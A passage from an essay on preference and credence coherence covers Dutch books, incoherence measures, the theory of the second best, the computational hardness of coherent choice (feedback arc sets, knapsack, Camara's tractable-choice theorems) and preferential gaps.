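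But the nearest ranking depends on how often he faces each choice. If the department head offers him a choice between A and C 1,000 times instead of 100, and he still picks C 60% of the time, then A ≻ B ≻ C conflicts with 615 of his choices and C ≻ A ≻ B with only 495. The nearest ranking is now C ≻ A ≻ B, although Mr. S. feels the same about every pair of jobs.

Apesteguia and Ballester also show that their method finds a person's true ranking if he has one and, for every pair, chooses the better option more often than the worse. Mr. S. does not meet these conditions, since his most frequent choices form a cycle. The method is a good way to correct occasional mistakes, but it doesn't settle which side Mr. S. should take in a real conflict.

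### Coherence is cheap

Mr. S. could also become perfectly coherent by allowing ties in his preferences. If he became indifferent among the three jobs and stopped caring about money, nobody could ever leave him worse off by his own standards, but he would have lost everything he cared about.

Whether this counts as a large change depends on how we measure it. Total indifference turns three preferences into ties but reverses none. If we count a tie as half a reversal, total indifference amounts to one and a half reversals, which is more than the single reversal needed to reach any of the three nearest rankings. It becomes the nearest repair if a tie counts as less than a third of a reversal.

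Nishimura considers a rule that treats everyone as indifferent among all options, whatever they choose. It satisfies five of his six conditions for a sensible way to infer preferences. The condition it breaks forbids concluding that someone finds X at least as good as Y if their choices show the opposite. Without a condition like that, an agent can become coherent by ranking its options alphabetically. *Coherence and Incoherence* (2025) makes the related point that a random collection of unrelated attitudes may contain no conflict even though the attitudes don't support one another.

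So an agent can easily become coherent if that is all it wants, but doing so while staying faithful to what it cared about before can be difficult.

### What did the agent care about?

An observer might try to work this out from the agent's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain behavior with a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation according to what the agent wants. The planner turns the reward function into actions, and includes all of the agent's skills and biases. The observer has to infer both from the actions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching it for longer would not help.

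Any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behavior. For example, if Mr. S. accepts every swap he is offered, there are several possible explanations.

- He wants nothing, and his planner makes him accept swaps regardless.
- He wants to accept every swap, and he is perfectly good at doing what he wants.
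- He wants to refuse every swap, and he is perfectly bad at doing what he wants.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out these silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Every correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce what Mr. S. does. The silly explanations contain hardly anything else, so they are about as simple as a correct explanation can be.

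The explanation that we would consider right has a similar problem. If we reverse the reward function and also make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever the reward function favors, the two changes cancel out. Mr. S. behaves exactly as before, and the program is barely longer. So we cannot even tell what he wants from its exact opposite by preferring simpler explanations.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the right explanation is much more complex than the silly ones, because it would have to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.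 A full account of those people's preferences would have to include the size of that difference.

Mr. S. may not be much better placed than an outside observer to work out what he really wants. He can ask himself, but his answers are also behavior, and such answers are not very stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what it would be rational to choose in Allais's example. People disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they heard an argument for one of the answers, as Savage had after his lunch with Allais.

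To infer what someone wants, we therefore need assumptions about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. People often agree about when others are being irrational, so they must share many of them. Methods for repairing preferences also rely on such assumptions. Nishimura trusts any preference that is not part of a cycle, and Apesteguia and Ballester assume that people choose what they really prefer more often than not.

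Mr. S. could make an assumption about himself. If he decides that money tempts him too easily, his preference for C over A was the mistake, and he should rank the jobs A ≻ B ≻ C. If he decides instead that he is too impressed by titles, he was wrong to prefer A to B and B to C, and he should rank the jobs C ≻ B ≻ A. This second ranking reverses two of his three preferences, so it is not among the nearest repairs.

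## Does becoming a little more coherent help?

Mr. S. can adopt a new ranking of three jobs in a moment, but an agent with thousands of opinions is more likely to correct a few at a time and may never finish. It then matters whether each correction helps or only complete coherence does. Most of the research on this question is about credences, because their incoherence is simple to measure with bets.

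### Ten cents per dollar staked

Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. De Finetti treated credences as betting prices, so on his view 60 cents is a fair price for Ann to pay for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If a bookie sells her both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. (If both of her credences were 0.4, the bookie would buy the two tickets from her instead.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that some versions of the argument assume Ann would make the bets, while others assume only that her credences make them acceptable.

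The bookie could sell Ann a thousand of each ticket and win $200, but that would not make her less coherent. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets. If a ticket's stake is the amount it can pay, Ann loses 20 cents on total stakes of $2, or 0.1 per unit staked. The bookie does best with equal stakes, and if one stake is at least one and a half times the other, Ann no longer loses for certain.

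Now suppose she lowers her credence in no rain to 0.5. The two tickets cost her $1.10, so she loses 10 cents, or 0.05 per unit staked. She is still incoherent, but her sure loss has halved.

In general, an agent has credences c₁, …, cₙ in n statements. The bookie picks a stake sᵢ for each statement, positive to sell the agent a ticket and negative to buy one from it. Let tᵢ be 1 in situations where statement i is true and 0 where it is false. The bookie's problem is to make L as large as possible, subject to

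s₁(c₁ − t₁) + … + sₙ(cₙ − tₙ) ≥ L in every possible situation,

|s₁| + … + |sₙ| ≤ 1.

The largest such L is the sure loss per unit staked. This is a linear program, a type of problem with well-known methods of solution. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that a different linear program has the same answer. Give each possible situation a probability, and make ε as small as possible, subject to

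cᵢ − ε ≤ P(statement i) ≤ cᵢ + ε for every i.

So the sure loss per unit staked is also a distance from coherence. It is the smallest ε such that the agent could become coherent without changing any credence by more than ε. If r is the probability of rain, Ann's original credences require r ≥ 0.6 − ε and 1 − r ≥ 0.6 − ε. Adding these gives 1 ≥ 1.2 − 2ε, so ε is at least 0.1, and r = 0.5 achieves that. After her correction the sum is 1 ≥ 1.1 − 2ε, and ε falls to 0.05. (Researchers have also used measures of incoherence to test language models.)

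The choice of measure affects which changes count as improvements. Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing the loss by the money the agent puts at risk. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in a contradiction. She pays 30 cents for a ticket that would pay $1 if the contradiction were true, and she loses all of it. If she lowers her credence to 0.01, she pays one cent and still loses all of it, so by this measure she has not improved. Dividing her loss by the $1 stake instead gives 0.3 before the change and 0.01 after, which is a more sensible result.

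### One correction at a time

Even by the more sensible measure, a reasonable correction can backfire. The following example applies four credences from De Bona and Staffel's *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) to the weather. Jane has a credence of 0.4 in rain with wind, 0.4 in rain without wind, 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain. Her credences in the two kinds of rain add up to only 0.8. The bookie buys a ticket from her on each kind, for 80 cents in total, and sells her a ticket on rain for 90 cents. She loses 10 cents on three tickets, or about 0.033 per unit staked.

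Jane notices the mismatch and lowers her credence in rain to 0.8. But now her credences in rain and no rain add up to only 0.9. The bookie buys tickets on both from her for 90 cents, and she has to pay out $1 on one of them. She again loses 10 cents, but on two tickets instead of three, so her sure loss has risen to 0.05 per unit staked. If the bookie faced a limit of $1 on each ticket rather than a limit on the total, her sure loss would be 10 cents before and after, so the correction would neither help nor hurt her.

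Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described this kind of problem in 1956, in their general theory of the second best. Suppose the best outcome requires several conditions, and one of them cannot be met. Then the best outcome still available will usually require breaking some of the others too. For example, a monopoly charges too much and so produces too little. But if its factory pollutes and the government cannot tax the pollution, breaking up the monopoly will increase both output and pollution, and people may end up worse off.

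Suppose that Jane can change only her credence in rain. If she sets it to 0.8, it equals the sum of her credences in the two kinds of rain but doesn't fit her credence in no rain. If she sets it to 0.85, it fits neither, but her sure loss is smaller, at 0.033 per unit staked, even though she now breaks two laws of probability slightly instead of obeying one of them exactly.

The theory gives a reason not to assume that an agent gains whenever it satisfies one more axiom. It does not imply that partial improvements usually do harm, or that an agent should leave its inconsistencies alone. It also applies only when the agent cannot remove some of its incoherence. If Jane can change her other credences, she can become coherent by raising her credence in each kind of rain to 0.45 and keeping 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for no rain.

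### Moving every credence together

Jane can also approach those coherent credences gradually, without her sure loss ever growing, if she moves each credence the same fraction of the way. For any set of bets the bookie might offer, her result then moves that same fraction of the way to what it would be at the coherent prices, where she cannot have a sure loss. So going halfway cuts her sure loss at least in half. This works for any coherent credences she moves toward in this way, whether the limit is on each stake or on the total.

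Improvements in accuracy are harder to guarantee. A common way to score the accuracy of credences is to subtract each credence from 1 if the statement is true or from 0 if it is false, square the results, and add them up. Lower scores are better. Here are Ann's scores.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Sure loss per unit staked | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
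| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When Ann lowered only her credence in no rain, she halved her sure loss, but her credences became more accurate if it rains and less accurate if it stays dry. Lowering both credences to 0.55 would also have halved her sure loss, and it would have made her more accurate whether or not it rains.

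De Bona and Staffel's *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) shows that an incoherent agent always becomes both less incoherent and more accurate if it moves in a straight line toward the nearest coherent credences. The scoring rule determines which credences count as nearest. If the rule uses squared errors, they are the nearest in ordinary geometric distance.

The scoring rule must also be continuous and add up the scores for single statements. It must lead anyone with coherent credences to expect those credences to score better than any others. It must also be convex, which means that the average of two credences never gets a worse score than the average of their two scores. Squared error meets all of these conditions, but philosophers disagree about whether every reasonable scoring rule is convex.

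A guaranteed improvement may still be the wrong one to make. In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek discusses Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, which is right, but his credence in tails is also 0.2. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If he goes halfway, to 0.35 and 0.35, he halves his sure loss and becomes more accurate however the coin lands, but his credence in heads no longer matches the chance he knows.

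But suppose he then has to choose between two gambles. The first is worth 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and the second is worth −1 if heads and 6 if tails. Given the real chances, the second is better, worth 4.6 on average against 3.8 for the first. If Joshua relies on his credence in heads, he chooses the second gamble as long as that credence is below 1/3, so his step toward coherence makes him switch to the worse one. He would do better to keep his credence in heads the same and raise his credence in tails to 0.5. That would also halve his sure loss, and it would give him a better average score than the step he took (0.41 against 0.545, where lower is better).

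Konek concludes that sure loss is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. This seems right, since a conspiracy theorist can be perfectly coherent. The nearest coherent credences are a reasonable target for someone who has no idea where the mistake is, but Joshua knows exactly which mistake he made. De Bona and Staffel agree that an agent who discovers the source of its incoherence should correct that error.

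### When new evidence arrives

Agents also learn while they are still incoherent. Babic (2021) argues in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that ordinary Bayesian updating can then make an agent relatively less coherent, depending on what it happens to observe.

In Babic's example, two people, whom we can call Carl and Dana, are unsure about a coin's chance of landing tails, θ. Each spreads credence over all the values from 0 to 1, which we can draw as a curve. Their credences are coherent only if the area under the curve is 1. Carl's curve is 1/(1 − θ), which has an infinite area. Dana's is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which has an area of π, so she is closer to coherence. They toss the coin once, and each multiplies their own curve by the probability of the result, θ for tails or 1 − θ for heads.

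| | Area under Carl's curve | Area under Dana's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | infinite | 3.14 |
| After tails | infinite | 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | 1.57 |

If the coin lands heads, Carl becomes perfectly coherent and overtakes Dana, although both responded to the evidence in the same way. Babic objects that a judgment about who is more rational should not depend on luck.

Dana gets closer to coherence however the coin lands, and the toss affects only her position relative to Carl. But whether a single agent improves can also depend on luck. Suppose someone thinks that a coin lands tails either 90% or 10% of the time, with credences of 0.9 and 0.3 in these possibilities. The credences add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 too high. After tails, the same multiplication gives 0.81 and 0.03, and the total is 0.16 too low. After heads, it gives 0.09 and 0.27, and the total is 0.64 too low.

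These results depend on leaving out the last step of Bayes' rule, dividing by the total so that the new credences add up to 1. Without that step, even a coherent agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have 0.45 and 0.05 after tails. Babic omits the step deliberately, because it would erase the incoherence he wants to compare. He adds that no rescaling could make Carl's original curve coherent, and that statisticians often start from curves like it. He also considers a reply based on the theory of the second best, that an already incoherent agent may do better not to follow Bayes' rule. He answers that this fits badly with the view that being closer to the ideal is better.

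De Bona and Staffel conclude instead that incoherent agents need a different way of updating. They recommend planning responses to evidence in a way that does not increase the agent's sure loss. For example, Jane, with her original four credences, might plan what credence to have in wind if she learns that it is raining. Any planned credence from 4/9 to 5/9 adds nothing to her sure loss, which is 10 cents if each stake is at most $1. A planned credence of 0.3 would raise it to 23 cents. An agent that learns the new fact and follows a recommended plan also ends up with coherent credences. So Babic's example is a good argument against one way of updating, but it does not show that learning has to make incoherence worse.

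### From credences to preferences

The theorems about straight paths and updating concern beliefs only. Konek's example involves a choice, but Joshua's preferences among the outcomes are coherent throughout.

Some of the reasoning also applies to preferences expressed as prices. Schervish and colleagues' measure also covers someone who will buy something at one price and sell it for less. The agent in Grace's example can lose a dollar by buying an apple for $2 and selling it for $1. If it moves these prices to $1.75 and $1.25, it can lose only 50 cents, so it benefits even before it settles on a single price.

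Schervish and colleagues also apply their measure to preferences between statistical tests. Many statisticians accept a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a hypothesis, however precise their data are. In one example, a statistician prefers this standard to a 10% standard when the data are precise, and to a 1% standard when the data are less precise. The first preference amounts to paying 72 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the hypothesis is true, and the second to selling the same ticket for 70 cents. The statistician would lose about 2.4 cents for every dollar risked.

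Cyclic preferences are a harder case. Mr. S. could lower the amount he would pay for each swap, so that a department head who charged him for all three would make less money. But the accuracy result has no obvious counterpart for his preferences, since there is no agreed truth for them to get closer to. Reversing his preferences one at a time may also create new cycles.

Suppose he likes a fourth job, D, less than A but more than B or C. To break his original cycle, he reverses his preference for A over B. He now prefers B to A, A to D, and D to B, which is another cycle. If he had reversed his preference for C over A instead, he would have had a consistent ranking of all four jobs, A ≻ D ≻ B ≻ C.

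## The computational cost of coherence

With four jobs, Mr. S. can avoid creating a new cycle by checking all 24 possible rankings before he changes anything. With twenty jobs, there are more than two quintillion. Whether he needs to check them all depends on which of four tasks he is doing, and the four differ enormously in difficulty. He may only want to know whether his preferences contain a cycle, or to adopt any coherent ranking. He may want the coherent ranking that reverses as few of his preferences as possible. And once his preferences are coherent, he still has to work out what to choose in every situation he meets.

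### Polynomial time and NP-hard problems

Computer scientists judge a method by how fast its number of steps grows with the size of the problem. Suppose one method takes n³ steps for n options, another takes 2ⁿ, and a computer performs a billion steps a second. For 60 options, the n³ method finishes in about 0.0002 seconds, while the 2ⁿ method takes more than 36 years. Adding a 61st option makes almost no difference to the n³ method but doubles the time for the 2ⁿ method. Since n³ is a polynomial, a problem the n³ method solves is tractable.

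Some problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, can be slow to solve but takes seconds to check (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list, such as "a or b or not c", can be true together.

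Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists believe that none exists (P ≠ NP), but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved it.

### Finding a cycle, and adopting any ranking

An agent with a strict preference between every two options can check for cycles by counting how many others each option beats. In a consistent ranking of four jobs, the counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0. After Mr. S. made the wrong repair, A beat only D, B beat A and C, C beat only A, and D beat B and C. Those counts are 1, 2, 1 and 2, so his preferences contained a cycle. With 1,000 options there are 499,500 preferences to count, which takes a computer a fraction of a second.

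Choices between lotteries with known probabilities are also easy to check. Each choice gives an inequality between sums of utilities, like the two in Allais's example, and a linear program can test whether any utilities satisfy them all.

Beliefs can be much harder to check for coherence than preferences. Suppose an agent is certain of each of a thousand conditions such as "a or b or not c". Its credences are coherent only if all the conditions can be true together, and determining whether they can is the satisfiability problem. So an agent may be unable to tell whether its beliefs are coherent, even if it can easily check its preferences for cycles.

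An agent can adopt a coherent ranking with almost no computation, for example by ranking its options alphabetically. It can keep at least half of its strict preferences by taking any ranking and its reverse, then choosing the one that agrees with more of them. This works because every strict preference agrees with one of the two rankings.

### Reversing as few preferences as possible

We can draw an agent's preferences as arrows between dots. The nearest coherent ranking reverses the fewest arrows, and computer scientists call the task of finding it the feedback arc set problem. Richard Karp included this problem in his 1972 list of hard problems. In the 2000s, several researchers proved that it is NP-hard even when the agent has compared every pair of options.

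But there are faster methods than checking every ranking. To find the best ranking of five options, for example, an agent can try each option in last place and look up the best ranking of the other four, which it has already worked out in the same way. Twenty options form about a million groups, so this takes roughly ten million steps instead of two quintillion. With 100 options, though, there are more than 10³⁰ groups.

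Becoming coherent takes less computation if an agent is already close to coherence. If the agent has compared every pair of options and its preferences contain a cycle, they contain a cycle of three options. It can find one such cycle, try reversing each of the three preferences in turn, and repeat after each reversal. If ten reversals are enough, it has to try at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

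The agent can also settle for a ranking that is nearly the best. In 2007, Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy found a polynomial-time method that gets as close to the minimum number of reversals as the agent likes, for instance within 1%, although the time grows steeply as the margin shrinks. A simpler method is to rank each option by how many others the agent prefers it to, which never requires more than five times the minimum. If the drinker who preferred wine 1 to wine 10 used this method, wines 9 and 10 would tie, as would wines 1 and 2. She would reverse between one and three preferences, depending on how she broke the ties, and the minimum is one.

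These approximations require the agent to have compared every pair. If it has left many pairs unranked, even a rough repair can be too hard to compute. Venkatesan Guruswami and others showed this in 2008 assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI has since proved, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, in October 2026. Unless P = NP, even if reversing 1% of an agent's preferences would remove every cycle, no polynomial-time method can always find a ranking that reverses fewer than 49%. Taking any ranking or its reverse, whichever reverses fewer preferences, already guarantees at most 50%.

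### Acting on a utility function

An agent that has repaired its preferences and has a utility function still has to find the option with the highest expected utility. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives the example of someone choosing which items to pack in a bag that can hold a weight of 265, so that their total value is as high as possible.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
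|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

A natural method is to take the items with the most value per unit of weight until nothing more fits. That gives items 1 to 5, worth a total of 322. But items 2, 5 and 8 weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. The packer who gets 322 has a sound utility function but has failed to maximize it.

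This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. In an experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, people had up to five minutes to solve versions with 10 to 12 items. About 77% found the best selection when the natural method led to it. Only about 7% did when they had to choose four items correctly before that method could find the rest.

Bossaerts and colleagues conclude that Savage's theory requires agents to solve an intractable problem, because an agent that obeys his axioms always finds its most preferred act. Anyone who always makes the best choice has solved that problem, whatever mental process they used, so it doesn't help Savage's defenders to reply that people only have to choose *as if* they maximized expected utility.

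This answer is convincing, but the experiment doesn't test it very well. A computer can try all 4,096 selections from 12 items instantly, so the results are better evidence about people than about intractability. The knapsack problem is also one of the easier NP-hard problems, since polynomial-time methods can get within 1% of the best value.

Bossaerts and colleagues also doubt that anyone could have complete preferences over the 1,024 baskets that can be made from ten products, let alone the baskets that can be made from a supermarket's 40,000. This argument is less persuasive, because a shopper who values a basket by adding up the values of its contents can compare any two baskets when she needs to, without first listing the others.

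### Many decisions at once

In the knapsack problem, the weight limit means that choosing one item can rule out another. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara proved that coherent choice can be intractable even without such a limit, if the value of one decision depends on others.

The agent in Camara's model makes n decisions at once, such as how much to buy of each of n products. An outcome is a list of numbers from 0 to 1, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one number for each decision. Each decision has its own short menu of lotteries, and the agent picks one from each menu, in any combination. The same chance event can affect several lotteries, as when two investments fail together. Forty decisions with two options each have only 80 menu entries in total but allow more than a trillion combinations.

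Camara calls an agent's choices rational if they maximize the expected value of some continuous utility function u on every menu. The choices are tractable if a computer program can produce them in a time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. The tractability axiom restricts only the agent's choices across all possible menus taken together, because a program could store the right answer for any single menu in advance.

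An agent can save a great deal of time by choice bracketing, which means making decisions separately instead of considering them all together. In the narrowest form, it makes each decision as if the others did not exist. This costs the agent nothing if its utility function is additively separable, meaning that

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric utility functions, whose value stays the same when two decisions swap their results. For example, a dollar from one investment is as good as a dollar from another. If P ≠ NP, an agent with a symmetric utility function can be both rational and tractable only if the function is additively separable. Its choices then look exactly like those of an agent that brackets narrowly.

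This excludes some ordinary preferences. For example, an investor might care only about total income and value each extra dollar less than the one before. Her utility function is symmetric but not additively separable, so she cannot maximize it tractably. Among investors who care only about total income, only those who value every dollar equally, and so are indifferent to risk, can maximize their utility tractably.

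### Fruit on four days

A variation on one of Camara's examples shows how bracketing goes wrong. Someone will want a piece of fruit on one of four equally likely days. One piece is worth 1 to her and extra pieces would spoil, so her utility is the largest of x₁, x₂ and x₃, the amounts of three fruits she has on that day. For each fruit, she must choose between two delivery plans.

| Fruit | Plan 1 delivers on | Plan 2 delivers on |
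|---|---|---|
| Apples | Monday and Thursday | Tuesday |
| Bananas | Monday | Wednesday |
| Cherries | Tuesday | Wednesday and Thursday |

If she decides about each fruit separately, she takes plan 1 for apples and plan 2 for cherries, because each delivers on two days instead of one. Then she has no fruit on Tuesday, whichever plan she chooses for bananas, and her expected utility is 0.75. If she took plan 1 for apples, plan 2 for bananas and plan 1 for cherries, she would have fruit on all four days and an expected utility of 1.

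With three fruits, she can easily try all eight combinations, but the problem is NP-hard when there can be any number of fruits and days. Each day works like a condition in a logic puzzle. To have fruit on Monday, for instance, she needs "plan 1 for apples or plan 1 for bananas". One can translate any list of two-part conditions into delivery plans this way, and finding the largest number of them that can be true together is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for choosing the plans would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Camara proves the theorem by finding a similar translation for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

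### Decisions that depend on a few others

Many decisions are not symmetric. For example, a winter coat can't substitute for a sandwich. In such cases, an agent can take some connections into account and still choose quickly. Suppose someone is choosing among ten cities and among five amounts of each of 30 products. The value of each product, such as a coat or sunscreen, depends on the city but not on the other products. She can work out the best amount of each product for each city, which takes 10 × 30 × 5 = 1,500 calculations, and then pick the best city. Trying every combination would take about 9 × 10²¹ calculations. Camara calls methods like hers dynamic choice bracketing.

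To state exactly how many connections an agent can handle, Camara calls decisions i and j separable if

u(x) = f(xᵢ, rest) + g(xⱼ, rest),

where "rest" stands for all the other decisions. Draw a dot for each decision and a line between every two that are not separable. Now delete dots, or merge two dots that have a line between them into one that keeps the lines of both, until every remaining dot has a line to every other. The largest number of dots that can remain is the Hadwiger number. The utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n. In the example with the cities, it is 2 for any number of products, because every line has the city at one end. For a symmetric utility function that is not additively separable, it is n.

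Camara proves that an agent can tractably maximize a Hadwiger-separable utility function on menus of separate decisions, as long as the function itself is easy to calculate. For the converse, that a rational and tractable agent must have a utility function of this kind, Camara assumed the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, no program can solve satisfiability in less than exponential time, even for conditions with three parts each and even with a crib sheet of polynomial length for each size of problem. (Tractability in this theorem also allows the agent a crib sheet.)

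The hypothesis has turned out to be false. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, and the version with crib sheets cannot be true if the ordinary one is false. So we no longer know whether Hadwiger separability is the boundary.

The refutation does not affect a weaker result in the same paper, which assumes only that no polynomial-time program can solve satisfiability, even with polynomial-length advice that depends only on the input's length (NP ⊄ P/poly). This result rules out utility functions whose Hadwiger number grows like a power of n, such as √n. It is not known whether functions whose Hadwiger number grows faster than log n but more slowly than any power of n can also be ruled out. The refutation also does not affect the theorem about symmetric functions, which needs only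 P ≠ NP.

### Doing better by violating the axioms

An agent whose real objective is intractable could adopt a simpler utility function and maximize that one instead. It would then be coherent, but possibly at a very high price. Suppose its objective is

√(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ),

and it faces 98 decisions and 100 equally likely situations. In each decision, it can take a "spread" ticket, which pays 1 in a single situation that no other ticket covers, or a "bunched" ticket, which pays 1 in situations 99 and 100. Taken separately, each bunched ticket looks twice as good as the spread one. An agent that brackets narrowly therefore takes 98 bunched tickets, and its expected result is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2. With one bunched ticket and 97 spread ones, it would get 1 in 99 situations out of 100, for an expected result of 0.99. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 situations, the agent that brackets would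 get only 2% of the best possible result.

Camara proves that every coherent and tractable agent has this problem if its objective is like this one and NP ⊄ P/poly. As the number of decisions grows, there are menus on which it gets a smaller and smaller share of the best possible result, with no lower limit above zero. Such an agent has to treat a growing number of its decisions separately, and the trap can consist of just those decisions. (Camara's proof uses the refuted hypothesis at this step, but the weaker result about powers of n can take its place, with a slower decline.)

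A simple "greedy" rule does much better. The agent makes its decisions in order and each time picks the option that adds most to what it already has, ignoring later decisions. With 98 decisions, it first takes a bunched ticket, worth 0.02. A second bunched ticket would add only about 0.008, so it takes a spread ticket, worth 0.01, in this and every later decision. It ends up with 0.99, the best possible result. The greedy rule guarantees at least half of the best result on every menu of this kind if the objective is easy to calculate, never goes down when the agent gets more, and has diminishing returns.

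But the greedy rule is not coherent, because it violates continuity by giving earlier decisions absolute priority over later ones. An agent can also combine the greedy rule with any coherent, tractable rule by computing both choices and taking whichever is better by its real objective. The agent then never does worse than the coherent rule and always gets at least half of the best result, but its choices do not maximize any single continuous utility function.

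This is a serious problem for the expectation that losses push agents into coherence, because here an agent would lose by becoming coherent. However, the result does not justify cyclic preferences like Mr. S.'s. Camara's agent has a coherent objective and violates the axioms only because it cannot pursue that objective exactly. It also chooses once from a large menu, so the theorem does not show how it would fare against someone who offered it a series of trades.

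### Hard cases and faster computers

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a method that is slow on some problems may be fast on nearly all the problems an agent meets. In the 2023 summary *Tractable Choice*, Camara imagines a method that takes one minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop after a minute and, if she had no answer yet, settle for something worse. Camara points out that the person's choices are then tractable but not strictly rational, since they are not always the best. So the theorems rule out perfect coherence for many objectives but allow an agent to be coherent nearly all the time. This fits Yudkowsky's forecast that capable agents will avoid the violations people can predict.

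Researchers mostly don't know how often agents meet hard cases. Bossaerts and colleagues report that many real problems have turned out to be hard in the few areas studied. But an observer may not be able to detect the difficulty from an agent's behavior. Federico Echenique and others proved in 2011 that if a finite record of a shopper's purchases fits any utility function, it also fits one that she could maximize tractably. Their model has budgets but no risk, unlike Camara's.

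All of these limits would disappear if P = NP and someone found a practical method for NP-hard problems. Basu and Sabin point out that a proof of P = NP might not provide a practical method, because a polynomial-time method can still be too slow to use. In November 2026, Aaronson put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, then raised it by a point after OpenAI and Anthropic proved a related conjecture about algebra.

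An agent can act coherently in larger problems if it has faster chips or reasons for longer before each answer, as recent language models do. How much larger depends on the method. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for n decisions, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more decisions in the same time. A method that took 2 to the power of √n steps could handle about 2,500 decisions in 10¹⁵ steps, and about 1,100 more with a thousand times as many steps. Even then, an agent that kept taking on more decisions would eventually have too many to consider together.

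## Avoiding losses without complete preferences, 2019 to 2025

An agent with too many options to compare could leave some of them unranked. It would not be coherent, since completeness is one of the four axioms, but its preferences need not be cyclic. If such an agent can avoid money pumps, the threat of losses gives it no reason to become coherent.

### Preferential gaps

Suppose Helen can become an accountant (A) or a musician (B), and she prefers neither to the other. To find out whether she is indifferent, we can add a dollar to the accountant's salary. If she were indifferent, she would now prefer to be an accountant, just as she would prefer an envelope with $11 to one with $10. But a dollar is unlikely to settle someone's choice of career. If Helen still has no preference, she has a preferential gap between the two jobs.

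The same test works with a pay cut. Let A− be the accountant's job with a dollar less. Helen prefers A to A−, but she has no preference between either job and B. We cannot represent this by giving unranked options the same utility, because u(B) would have to equal both u(A) and u(A−).

Elliott Thornley describes one way such a gap could arise. Suppose Helen scores each job for enjoyment and for money. Accountancy gets 0 for enjoyment and 10 for money, and music gets the reverse. She thinks enjoyment deserves a weight somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to money, and she prefers one job to another only if it does better at every weight in that range. If enjoyment has a weight of 0.4, accountancy wins by 6 to 4, and if it has a weight of 0.6, music wins by 6 to 4. Raising accountancy's money score from 10 to 11 changes neither result. Accountancy would win throughout the range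 only if its money score exceeded 15.

The student who could not decide how much wealth should count in a partner could also leave the weights open, and rank two partners only when their order is the same at every weight she finds reasonable.

### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth described agents like this in *Why Subagents?* (2019), five years before his theorem with David Lorell about the agent that stays put. In his example, two people share a pizza. One likes pepperoni and the other likes mushrooms, and they change their order only if neither objects. They would swap a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for one with both, but they would never swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse.

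Committees like this can represent any preferences among a finite number of options, as long as the preferences have no cycles and the agent accepts what follows from them by transitivity. The number of members in the smallest such committee is called the order dimension. Helen's preferences need two members, one who ranks A ≻ A− ≻ B and one who ranks B ≻ A ≻ A−. Both prefer A to A−, but they disagree about whether B is better or worse than those two.

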